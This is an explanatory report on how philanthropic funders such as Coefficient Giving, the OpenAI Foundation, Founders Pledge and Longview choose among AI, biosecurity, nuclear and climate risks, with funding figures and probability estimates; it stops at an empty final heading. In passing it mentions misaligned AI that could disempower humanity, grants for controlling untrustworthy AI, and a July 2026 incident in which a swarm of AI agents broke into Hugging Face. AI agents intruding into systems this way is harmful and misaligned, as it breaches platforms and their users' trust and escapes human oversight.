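# How philanthropic funders choose between AI, biotechnology and other catastrophic risks

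## The funders, their money and the choice they face

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving that aims to make worldwide disasters less likely or less deadly. Its main subjects are artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the AI part to two research groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford. A few private donors paid for the early work. In the 2010s, more donors came from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given sum. The movement also encouraged explicit calculation, which some of the largest funders still use to choose what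 to support.

### The risks and the kinds of work

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, from mass death or lasting economic collapse to human extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed 500 million people would cause harm on this scale. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* covers dangers that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

Existential risk is the narrower class of risks that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives an example in a call for proposals reproduced by Longterm Wiki. It says that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out. A pandemic that killed 500 million people would probably not be existential, because billions of survivors could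 rebuild. A donor who counts the lives of future generations will treat these two disasters very differently, while one who counts only people alive today may see much less difference between them.

Because most of these events may never happen, funders often compare grants by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people. Its expected value is 0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 lives, or $1,000 per life. Suppose also that $10 million spent on malaria nets would almost certainly save 2,000 lives, at $5,000 each. The pandemic grant has the higher expected value as long as its chance of success is better than 1 in 50,000. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the nets are twice as good.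 The method's main weakness is that nobody can measure probabilities that small. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, used the same reasoning without the arithmetic to explain the organisation's early interest in AI. He told Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

The money pays for several different kinds of work. One is technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two main outside groups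 to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this sort of capacity would not exist without philanthropy, partly because government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

Governance work concerns the laws, standards, institutions, company policies and international agreements that determine how people build and use a technology. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funds backchannel diplomacy, which consists of unofficial meetings between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers. It estimates that philanthropists together give $1 million to $4 million a year to such programmes involving the United States. A governance grant that would be small for a research laboratory can therefore be a large share of its field's funding.

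Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or engineered ones. One tool is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask with a tight rubber-like seal that filters out airborne germs even if no one has identified them. Berger sets out a four-part plan in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The first part includes these masks, and the others are buildings and infrastructure that resist contamination, systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and medicines or vaccines that scientists can develop quickly.

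AI and biological risks overlap. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for people to obtain novel biological weapons. Safeguards on an AI model might therefore prevent a pandemic, and stockpiled respirators might limit the harm if someone misused a model to start one. A funder who treats the two risks as separate categories has to decide where such grants belong and avoid counting their benefits twice.

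### Who gives, and how much

The table compares seven funders. The OpenAI Foundation's figure comes from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's figure and EA Funds' grant sizes come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a set of funder profiles on the Effective Altruism Forum. A dash means that no reliable yearly total was found.

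| Funder | Type | Source of money | Fields | Latest yearly giving, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser to donors | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | AI, biosecurity; also global health, farm animals, housing, economic growth | Over $1 billion (2025) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity that controls OpenAI | Its stake in OpenAI | AI, biosecurity, cybersecurity; also disease research, jobs, community groups | About $41 million (2025) |
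| Founders Pledge | Charity that advises entrepreneurs | Entrepreneurs and other donors | AI, biosecurity, nuclear and great-power conflict; also climate | — |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | Wealthy individuals | AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons | Over $60 million (2025) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant programme | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Mostly AI | — |
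| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | Several private donors | AI | — |
| EA Funds | Pooled funds open to the public | Individual donors | AI, biosecurity; also global health, animals | — (single grants of $5,000 to $200,000) |

The last column covers every cause a funder supports, and for the two biggest names it is a poor guide to spending on catastrophes.

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its spending grew by more than half in 2025, and over $200 million of that year's total came from other donors. Smith reported in September 2026 that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Berger told him it had already spent more than twice the 2025 total, so the final figure may well exceed $2 billion.

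Much of this money has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving has backed malaria vaccine trials, campaigns to build more housing and efforts to improve the lives of farm animals. In 2026 it set aside $175 million for the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure was less than 16% of the year's total. The full share for catastrophic risk is larger because it also includes AI governance and biosecurity.

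A doubled total also doesn't imply doubled spending on AI. Berger warned in March 2026 that the AI part might not rise dramatically that year. Staff time was scarce, and he preferred to use some of it to help new organisations start, even where larger grants to existing ones would have moved money faster. The new organisations could then take much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. He had in mind a precedent from 2019, when Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

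The OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth but less of a track record. It controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and held about 26% of it after a restructuring in October 2025. According to its tax filing, the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

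In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The following March, the foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across its programmes, including some early payments towards the $25 billion. It seems to be on schedule. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). A billion dollars is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

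It is harder to establish how much of this goes to catastrophic risk. Almost none did in 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit gave $40.5 million of its roughly $41 million to 208 community nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave only $7.6 million, but that included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

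Around the middle of 2026, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the AI resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. His *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas for this money: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, control over AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The last is hardly a global catastrophic risk, so $130 million is an upper limit on what that batch of grants contributed to reducing such risks. The foundation also continued its other giving, announcing $100 million for life sciences in April and giving $50 million in October to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The $25 billion pledge is likewise an upper limit, because an unknown part of it will pay for disease research.

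The other funders in the table are small compared with these two, but so are some of the fields they enter. Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity totals tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also argues that a smaller funder can act where the big ones are too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular actors. For example, it helped create a forum on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences, and other funders then joined. Donors should bear in mind that Founders Pledge is making a case for itself, though the sums involved make it plausible. EA Funds works at the smallest scale, funding individuals, independent researchers and new projects that a billion-dollar foundation might never consider.

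A further source of money may soon be far larger than most of those in the table. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). Olson (2026) calculated in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the stake would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises by 50% above an undisclosed baseline.

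Anthropic plans to set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright, rather than as a nonprofit registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the usual form for an American charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic wants to be able to pay money directly to groups of people as well as to nonprofits. Stockholders still have to approve the plan, and Anthropic has not published detailed rules for running the fund or a timetable for its payments. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which would close off one route to influencing AI law.

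It is also unclear whether the fund will pay for work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has spoken mainly of nonprofit donations, direct payments and help with AI's effects on jobs, and it intends to keep its own safety research inside the company. For now the fund is only a possible funder. Personal giving may matter sooner. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge, an employee matching scheme and the new fund together set aside roughly 20% of the company's shares for public purposes. Forecasts of new AI wealth are large, but much of that wealth will belong to individuals who have not yet said what they will support.

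### The decisions in order

A new foundation with $50 million a year and no prior commitments has to start with a short list of risks, since it cannot investigate every possible catastrophe. The list will probably include engineered pandemics and advanced AI, but the foundation will need reasons to include or exclude nuclear war, asteroids and extreme climate change. It must then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be, mostly without past cases to count.

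More money can achieve little against a large risk if other funders have already funded the best opportunities, or if nobody knows how to reduce the risk. So the foundation also has to estimate what the marginal dollar, the next one it gives, would achieve for each risk. With those estimates it can divide the $50 million and decide how much to spend this year and how much to hold back.

The foundation faces harder choices within each field. In AI, it can pay for governance or technical research. In biotechnology, it can pay for rules, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA, or for physical defences, such as respirators and clean indoor air. If it chooses governance, it has to pick a grantee, agree on what the grant should change, and later work out whether the grant contributed to the change. It must also face objections to its own role, including that some funders hold stakes in the companies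 whose products they worry about and that funders are unelected.

The order matters because early errors carry into later decisions. If a foundation overestimates the probability of an AI catastrophe tenfold, it will, other things equal, overestimate by the same factor the expected value of every grant to reduce that risk, however carefully it compares grantees.

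## Drawing up a short list of risks

Many funders in this field use three tests to draw up a short list with little effort. Importance depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Neglectedness is how little other people spend on the problem, and older texts discuss its opposite, "crowdedness". Tractability is how far extra money would help. Funders can score a risk on each test and multiply the scores, but a first screen relies mostly on rough judgments, and a very poor result on one test can be enough to drop a risk.

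The best documented screen is Berger's 2014 *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, which compared the main candidates for a new programme at Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project and part of GiveWell. Berger thought that catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability. They are neglected partly because much of the benefit of preventing them goes to future generations, who can't vote or complain, and the rest is spread thinly over everyone alive. They are hard to work on because humanity has little practice with such events, and a funder may never find out whether its grants made a difference. Berger tentatively decided that the importance and neglectedness of these risks outweighed the difficulty of working on them.

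The evidence behind this screening was thin, as it usually is at this stage. A companion review, Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), drew mainly on conversations with two specialists. One of them, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, warned that people who think the risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them. Berger added that most of the people who compared such risks had ties to effective altruism, as his own organisation did. A screen based on their advice could easily overlook the same things they do.

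The table summarises his judgments as they stood in 2014.

| Risk | Importance | Money already in the field | Tractability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 per century | NASA and a private foundation | Good | Set aside |
| Volcanic eruptions | Under 1% per century | Little philanthropy | Poor | Set aside |
| Geomagnetic storms | Disputed | Little philanthropy | Unclear | More study |
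| Antibiotic resistance | Serious, but no threat to civilisation | Others likely to act | Not the deciding test | Set aside |
| Climate change | Could be worse than expected | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year from US philanthropists | Not the deciding test | Set aside, except geoengineering |
| Nuclear weapons | Among the highest | Tens of millions a year from philanthropists | Unclear | Set aside as crowded |
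| Biosecurity | High, now and later | About $5 billion from the US government, very little philanthropy | Promising | First |
| Geoengineering | High if climate change goes badly | About $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments | Promising | Second |
| Artificial intelligence | Extreme, but most experts were doubtful | A few million a year at most | Unclear | Third, provisionally |

### Natural and human-caused risks

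Berger first concluded that natural risks are probably smaller than human-caused ones. His general argument is based on how long our species has survived. Assuming that is 300,000 years, a 10% chance of extinction in each 10,000-year period would have left humans about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of surviving until now. Humans did survive, so the natural risk was probably lower than 10% per period. The same record doesn't show that the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered germs is low, because they have existed for only a few decades.

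Berger noted a weakness in this argument. Only survivors can look back at their record. If any species needs 300,000 years to develop science, every scientist will find that their species has survived for 300,000 years, whether it was safe or merely lucky.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked through both the argument and the objection. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, which makes the probability of surviving for t years e^(−μt). They then asked which rates would make it very unlikely for our species to survive 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of its age. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the probability of surviving that long is 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it is about one in a million. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from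 the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

To test the objection, they assumed that species develop the ability to do science at random times. If extinction were very common, most species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence that the risk of extinction is low. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the upper limits on that risk by less than a factor of two.

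The correction fails if science almost never arrives early, for example because it always takes a fixed 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing of human development seems to have varied a lot, so science could have arrived much earlier.

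Humanity's survival record is good evidence about the risk of natural extinction. It's much weaker evidence about smaller natural catastrophes, because humanity could lose a tenth of its population and still survive. It also doesn't cover natural dangers that modern life has made worse, such as a disease that spreads by air travel. Funders therefore still have to look at each hazard separately.

Human-caused risks have no comparable record, so only rough comparisons are possible. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even the lower figure would imply a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year. That is over four times the most cautious limit on natural extinction risk. Both inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the natural risk to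 be larger.

Asteroids are the best understood natural hazard. Berger used a US National Research Council estimate that an impact large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" has a yearly probability of 1 in 700,000, or 1 in 7,000 per century. An impact like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million. NASA had already tracked 93% of the asteroids in the first group, however, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk, from the untracked 7%, was about 1 in 100,000 per century. Comets, which are harder to spot, may add about as much again. Asteroid tracking was clearly useful, but NASA was already doing most of it.

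Large volcanic eruptions are much more likely than catastrophic asteroid impacts, but estimates of their frequency are much less certain. Berger thought that eruptions big enough to cause major crop failures happen at most once every 10,000 years, which implies less than a 1% chance per century. For eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate of once every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of once every 17,000 years. The 2018 estimate implies a chance of about 0.6% per century, about 600 times the chance of a catastrophic impact by an untracked asteroid.

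A very large volcanic eruption might also do less damage than its size suggests. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found signs that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Berger ranked volcanoes low mainly because nobody can prevent an eruption or predict one well. A funder could still prepare for the failed harvests that would follow. He left that possibility open, but when his colleagues looked at food security the next year, they found no agreement on which projects were promising. Volcanoes therefore dropped off the list because no one had a good plan, which could change more easily than a low probability of eruption.

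Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the Sun. A storm of the size expected once in 200 years has about a 40% chance of occurring in any given century, but estimates of the damage differed. One consultant thought such a storm could black out the world for years, while in one model about 10% of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years. Berger wanted more research before deciding.

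Antibiotic resistance was easier to rule out. Humanity lived without antibiotics until about 1940, so losing them would be a public health disaster but probably wouldn't end civilisation. Berger also expected others to act as the problem grew.

### Why biosecurity came first and AI third

Berger set aside the natural hazards, nuclear weapons and most climate work, which left three risks. He thought each could do enough harm to change the long-term course of civilisation, might well have at least a 1% chance of doing so within 50 to 100 years, and received very little philanthropic funding.

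Biosecurity came first because the case for its importance was the most solid. Natural pandemics, especially influenza, were already a threat, and biotechnology could create worse ones later. A funder could work on both, so its money would do some good even if the more speculative danger never arrived. The US government spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation still active in it. He saw an opportunity there, because a small grant might influence how the government spent a far larger sum. Many of the people he consulted thought the country was poorly prepared, but he did not yet know which grants to make.

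Geoengineering came second. Berger meant solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It might offer a cheap, fast response if climate change turned out much worse than expected, but one small country might also be able to afford to try it alone, which could start a conflict. Berger therefore thought both research and rules were worth funding, and scientists told him that they were interested but lacked money. Critics feared that such research would weaken support for cutting emissions. Berger took the objection seriously but thought that outcome fairly unlikely. He stressed that he wanted better information and better rules, either of which could make geoengineering less likely to be used as well as more likely.

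AI provisionally came third. Berger accepted that machines might surpass people at most intellectual work within decades, but most AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. He was inclined to defer to them, but not entirely, because he had not seen any credible AI researcher publicly make a rigorous case for the lack of concern. A rigorous assessment seemed worth funding even if it confirmed the majority view. He expected AI to get less money than the other two risks.

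Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note of disagreement to the same article. He too accepted that expert opinion was mostly against early work on AI, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify it even if the chance of making a difference was low. He also asked why so few people were working on the problem. Others might have had good grounds for thinking that nothing needed doing yet, but he guessed that they had simply neglected a reasonable chance to help.

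The two men therefore disagreed about how much weight to give a majority opinion when few of the people who hold it have studied the question closely. Karnofsky's argument has held up better, and Berger's recent account of the organisation's early interest in AI is close to it. A funder drawing up a list today can learn from their decision to publish the disagreement, which let readers see which assumption had put AI in third place and let the organisation check that assumption later.

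### What happened to the 2014 list

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI, and Open Philanthropy paused its own investigation and sent two people. An open letter after the conference convinced the staff that a wide range of experts saw real risks and useful preparatory research. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. In its 2015 update, Open Philanthropy called AI highly important, but Musk's gift had made it harder to tell how neglected the field still was.

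Open Philanthropy kept biosecurity first because it thought this the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI. It also had a practical reason, which was not one of the three tests: the field was large and complicated enough to keep a full-time specialist busy. AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms formed a second group, where staff would look for unusually good grants without building a programme. This group also included work that could help against several catastrophes at once, such as protecting food supplies.

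The organisation gave up its plan to commit early to a few causes. Instead, it drew up a longer list and looked for high-priority causes where it could also make a strong grant or hire a strong candidate. That probably helped AI, which might not have been chosen if the organisation had committed to only two or three causes.

Funding for AI risk then grew quickly. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, and their foundation then gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. By 2025 Coefficient Giving was spending more than five times that much a year on technical AI safety alone.

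Geoengineering, by contrast, ranked second in 2014 but later fell off Open Philanthropy's list. In July 2025 the organization's website listed four areas under global catastrophic risks: biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, advanced AI, forecasting, and building up the field as a whole. Geomagnetic storms, nuclear weapons and climate change were also absent. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a reason for dropping geoengineering, but its 2015 update may contain part of the answer. Few researchers worked on the subject, so a specialist would have had to encourage interest among people who weren't asking for money, and the staff were unsure whether that was wise. If so, Open Philanthropy dropped geoengineering because it lacked suitable grantees, and nobody had shown that the danger was smaller than Berger thought.

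### Nuclear weapons and an exclusion that expired

Berger left nuclear weapons off the list because other philanthropists were already funding work on them, although he thought their potential for extreme harm was as great as that of the subjects he chose. A fuller review, Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, put this funding at $31 million a year between 2010 and 2012. Apart from climate change, the risks on Berger's list received no more than a few million each.

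Two large American foundations supplied about two-thirds of that money, so the field would stay crowded only as long as they kept funding it. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York each gave about $10 million a year. The Hewlett Foundation was already winding down its nuclear programme, and the Sloan Foundation had left. Two other prominent funders, the Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, had begun to withdraw in the 2000s, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance*.

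In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave nuclear security funding after a final round of about $30 million. Its programme had aimed to end the production and stockpiling of the material used in nuclear weapons, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals in the time it had allowed. This was a judgment about tractability, and MacArthur did not claim that the danger had fallen. Its 2024 evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, acknowledged that it had left at a sensitive moment. By the end of the programme, nearly half of the ten core organisations it had tried to sustain had found some replacement money.

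The effect on the field's budget was hard to predict. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that philanthropists gave about $47 million a year before MacArthur's exit, including about $15 million from MacArthur. (MacArthur's own total of roughly $100 million for 2015 to 2020 implies slightly more.) Longview Philanthropy had just started a nuclear programme and expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a modest fall to $42 million a year (47 − 15 + 10).

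The expected $10 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, never came because FTX collapsed in November 2022. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, reports that Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear work in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap either. It had raised its funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar it required of a grant, and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity. Subtracting $15 million from $47 million leaves $32 million, close to the figure of about $30 million a year in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*.

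In 2014, almost exactly the same amount was enough for the field to count as crowded. The two estimates may cover slightly different grants, and $30 million buys less after inflation, but the total alone is a weak reason to reopen the question. The stronger reasons are that the danger has grown and that the remaining money does not fund some of the most important work.

Founders Pledge argues that China's nuclear build-up may produce three nuclear superpowers, while the theory and habits of deterrence come from a contest between two. It also argues that the largest wars are disproportionately worse than smaller ones. Its report *Philanthropy to the right of boom* compares a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people with an all-out war that kills 1 billion. Other things equal, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much. A small attack may be far more likely and easier to stop,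 but those differences would have to be very large to outweigh that ratio.

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so experts cannot test their theories about what prevents one or keeps it small. Founders Pledge argues that when a funder can't tell which approach works best, it may do better to back those that others ignore. It identifies these as measures that matter after the first weapon has gone off, such as hotlines between governments and research on how to stop a limited war from spreading.

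Funders have reasons beyond nuclear war to work on relations between great powers. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) describes international stability as a factor in several of the biggest risks. Hostile governments are less likely to agree on limits for AI or to cooperate against a pandemic. Founders Pledge now treats cooperation between great powers as a precondition for handling powerful new technologies safely, which is why it funds the backchannel diplomacy described earlier.

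Longview's case rests more on tractability. A small circle of officials and advisers makes nuclear policy, so a modest grant can reach them. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for unofficial talks between major powers, training for experts who may later enter government, and detailed proposals that officials can use when political conditions allow. It also studies how AI might affect nuclear stability. Carl Robichaud, who runs the programme, was the Carnegie officer whom Open Philanthropy (2014) interviewed for its nuclear review.

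The one impressive precedent is the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle weapons. MacArthur and Carnegie money is widely believed to have played a major part in its passage. The programme eliminated 7,514 warheads, about 15% of the combined American and Soviet total when it began, according to Coefficient Giving. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and such opportunities are rare. MacArthur spent years and about $100 million on its last nuclear programme without seeing a way to reach its goal. Gains can also be lost. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired, and no successor is under negotiation.

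Both organisations are raising money for this work, but the demand for grants supports their case. In April 2025 they joined Carnegie and others in a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, as Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications. The members chose 12 and awarded $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview helped fund ten of the projects, and Founders Pledge backed one, on crisis communication between nuclear rivals.

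Longview Philanthropy says that the promising proposals came to more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. The total may be inflated, because the funders themselves judged which proposals were promising and applicants ask for more when they hear of a new fund. Still, it is hard to call the field crowded when funders turn away nine-tenths of the work they like.

### Where climate change fits

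Many funders in this field leave climate change off their list of catastrophic risks, or handle it separately, because so many other people are working on it, although it is clearly dangerous enough to belong there. Berger estimated in 2014 that American philanthropists gave hundreds of millions of dollars a year to climate change, around ten times what they gave to nuclear security. Founders Pledge keeps climate in a separate programme, while MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) shows climate and AI side by side among the foundation's largest programmes.

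A catastrophic-risk funder who still wants to work on climate has to look for parts of the field that the big donors miss. Berger's answer was geoengineering, and nuclear energy may be another. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) cites a Founders Pledge analysis that found only 0.1% to 0.2% of climate philanthropy supports nuclear energy. But the foundation was announcing a coalition to raise money for nuclear energy, and the figure leaves out the large sums that governments and companies invest in reactors, so the small share is only a reason to investigate.

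### How screening goes wrong

A common error is to define the categories too broadly. Nuclear security looked crowded in 2014, but Founders Pledge later searched a database of peace and security grants and found that work on what happens after the first nuclear strike received at most one-thirtieth of the money, which would be $1 million a year on an annual budget of $30 million. A funder who rejected nuclear security because of its total funding would also have rejected this poorly funded part of it.

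Funders can just as easily go too narrow. Almost any field has some corner with no funding, often because the idea is bad. Founders Pledge therefore asks why other funders stay away. Some foundations avoid funding research on planning for nuclear war because it looks hawkish or embarrasses their boards, but neither reason affects how much good a grant would do. Others fear that such research makes nuclear war seem winnable and so more likely. If they are right, that is a good reason not to fund it.

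Present spending can also mislead. A reader who commented on the Forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* pointed out that a neglected subject would attract more money if the danger became more immediate. If scientists came to expect more than 3°C of warming, for instance, far more people would fund preparations for it. The point is stronger for climate, which changes over decades, than for a nuclear war, which might end before funders could respond.

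Another mistake is to count government money as philanthropy. Toma contrasts the $42 million she expected from private donors with $63.4 billion a year from the US government, most of which pays for the nuclear forces themselves. Adding the two would make nuclear risk look like one of the best funded causes in the world. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American stockpile, classed only $1.9 billion of its $12.6 billion budget request as work against the spread of nuclear weapons. A former official told Coefficient Giving that the government spent very little on nuclear policy development or education, where most of the philanthropy went.

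Government money matters when it buys the same thing a donor would. NASA was already tracking asteroids, so a private donor had less to add. In biosecurity, Berger treated the government's $5 billion partly as money a donor could try to influence. The relevant figure is spending on the particular job a donor would fund, which a national budget total rarely shows.

The last error is never revisiting the list. Rechecking need not cost much. When MacArthur announced its exit from nuclear security, Founders Pledge had to decide whether the field would really be short of money. *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes how Founders Pledge made a small grant to find out, since the answer could affect where funders sent more than $7 million. The grant led to Toma's study. She hedged her forecast with a list of uncertainties, including Longview's future budget, but the collapse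 of FTX overturned the forecast within months.

Next to each risk it rejects, a funder can write down the fact that the decision depends on, so that it knows to reconsider if that fact changes. For nuclear weapons in 2014, the fact was that MacArthur and Carnegie were still funding the field. For volcanoes, it was the lack of any useful way to predict an eruption or protect the food supply. The funder should do the same for the risks it accepts. AI made the list in 2014 partly because hardly anyone was funding work on it, which is no longer true.

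## Estimating how likely and how severe each catastrophe is

Funders can't estimate these risks as an insurer would, by counting past events, because neither an engineered pandemic nor an AI system that escaped human control has ever killed a tenth of humanity. The figures funders use are therefore judgments, which are easy to misuse without knowing who made them and what question those people were answering.

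### Individual judgments and surveys

The best-known estimates come from the 2020 book *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the study of natural extinction rates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and about 17% from all causes. These figures cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but never recover.

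Ord's numbers are one careful person's opinion, and other people's estimates differ enormously. Hadshar's comparison of published estimates of AI risk lists 5.8% by 2070 from the Future Fund and 0.0005% by 2120 from a sceptic named Fodor. Ord's figure for AI is 20,000 times Fodor's. The estimates use slightly different definitions and dates, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

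Surveys let funders draw on many opinions instead of one. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 skilled forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to a summary of the paper, the specialists' answer was 5% and the forecasters' was well below that. The specialists also thought the risk would fall by a fifth if nuclear states systematically reviewed their safeguards against accidental launch, which would take their estimate from 5% to 4%. The forecasters expected half that reduction.

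People who answer a survey usually gain nothing by being right. Forecasting tournaments fix this by scoring predictions against what happens. However, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that standard tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy takes decades to arrive and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones.

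### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

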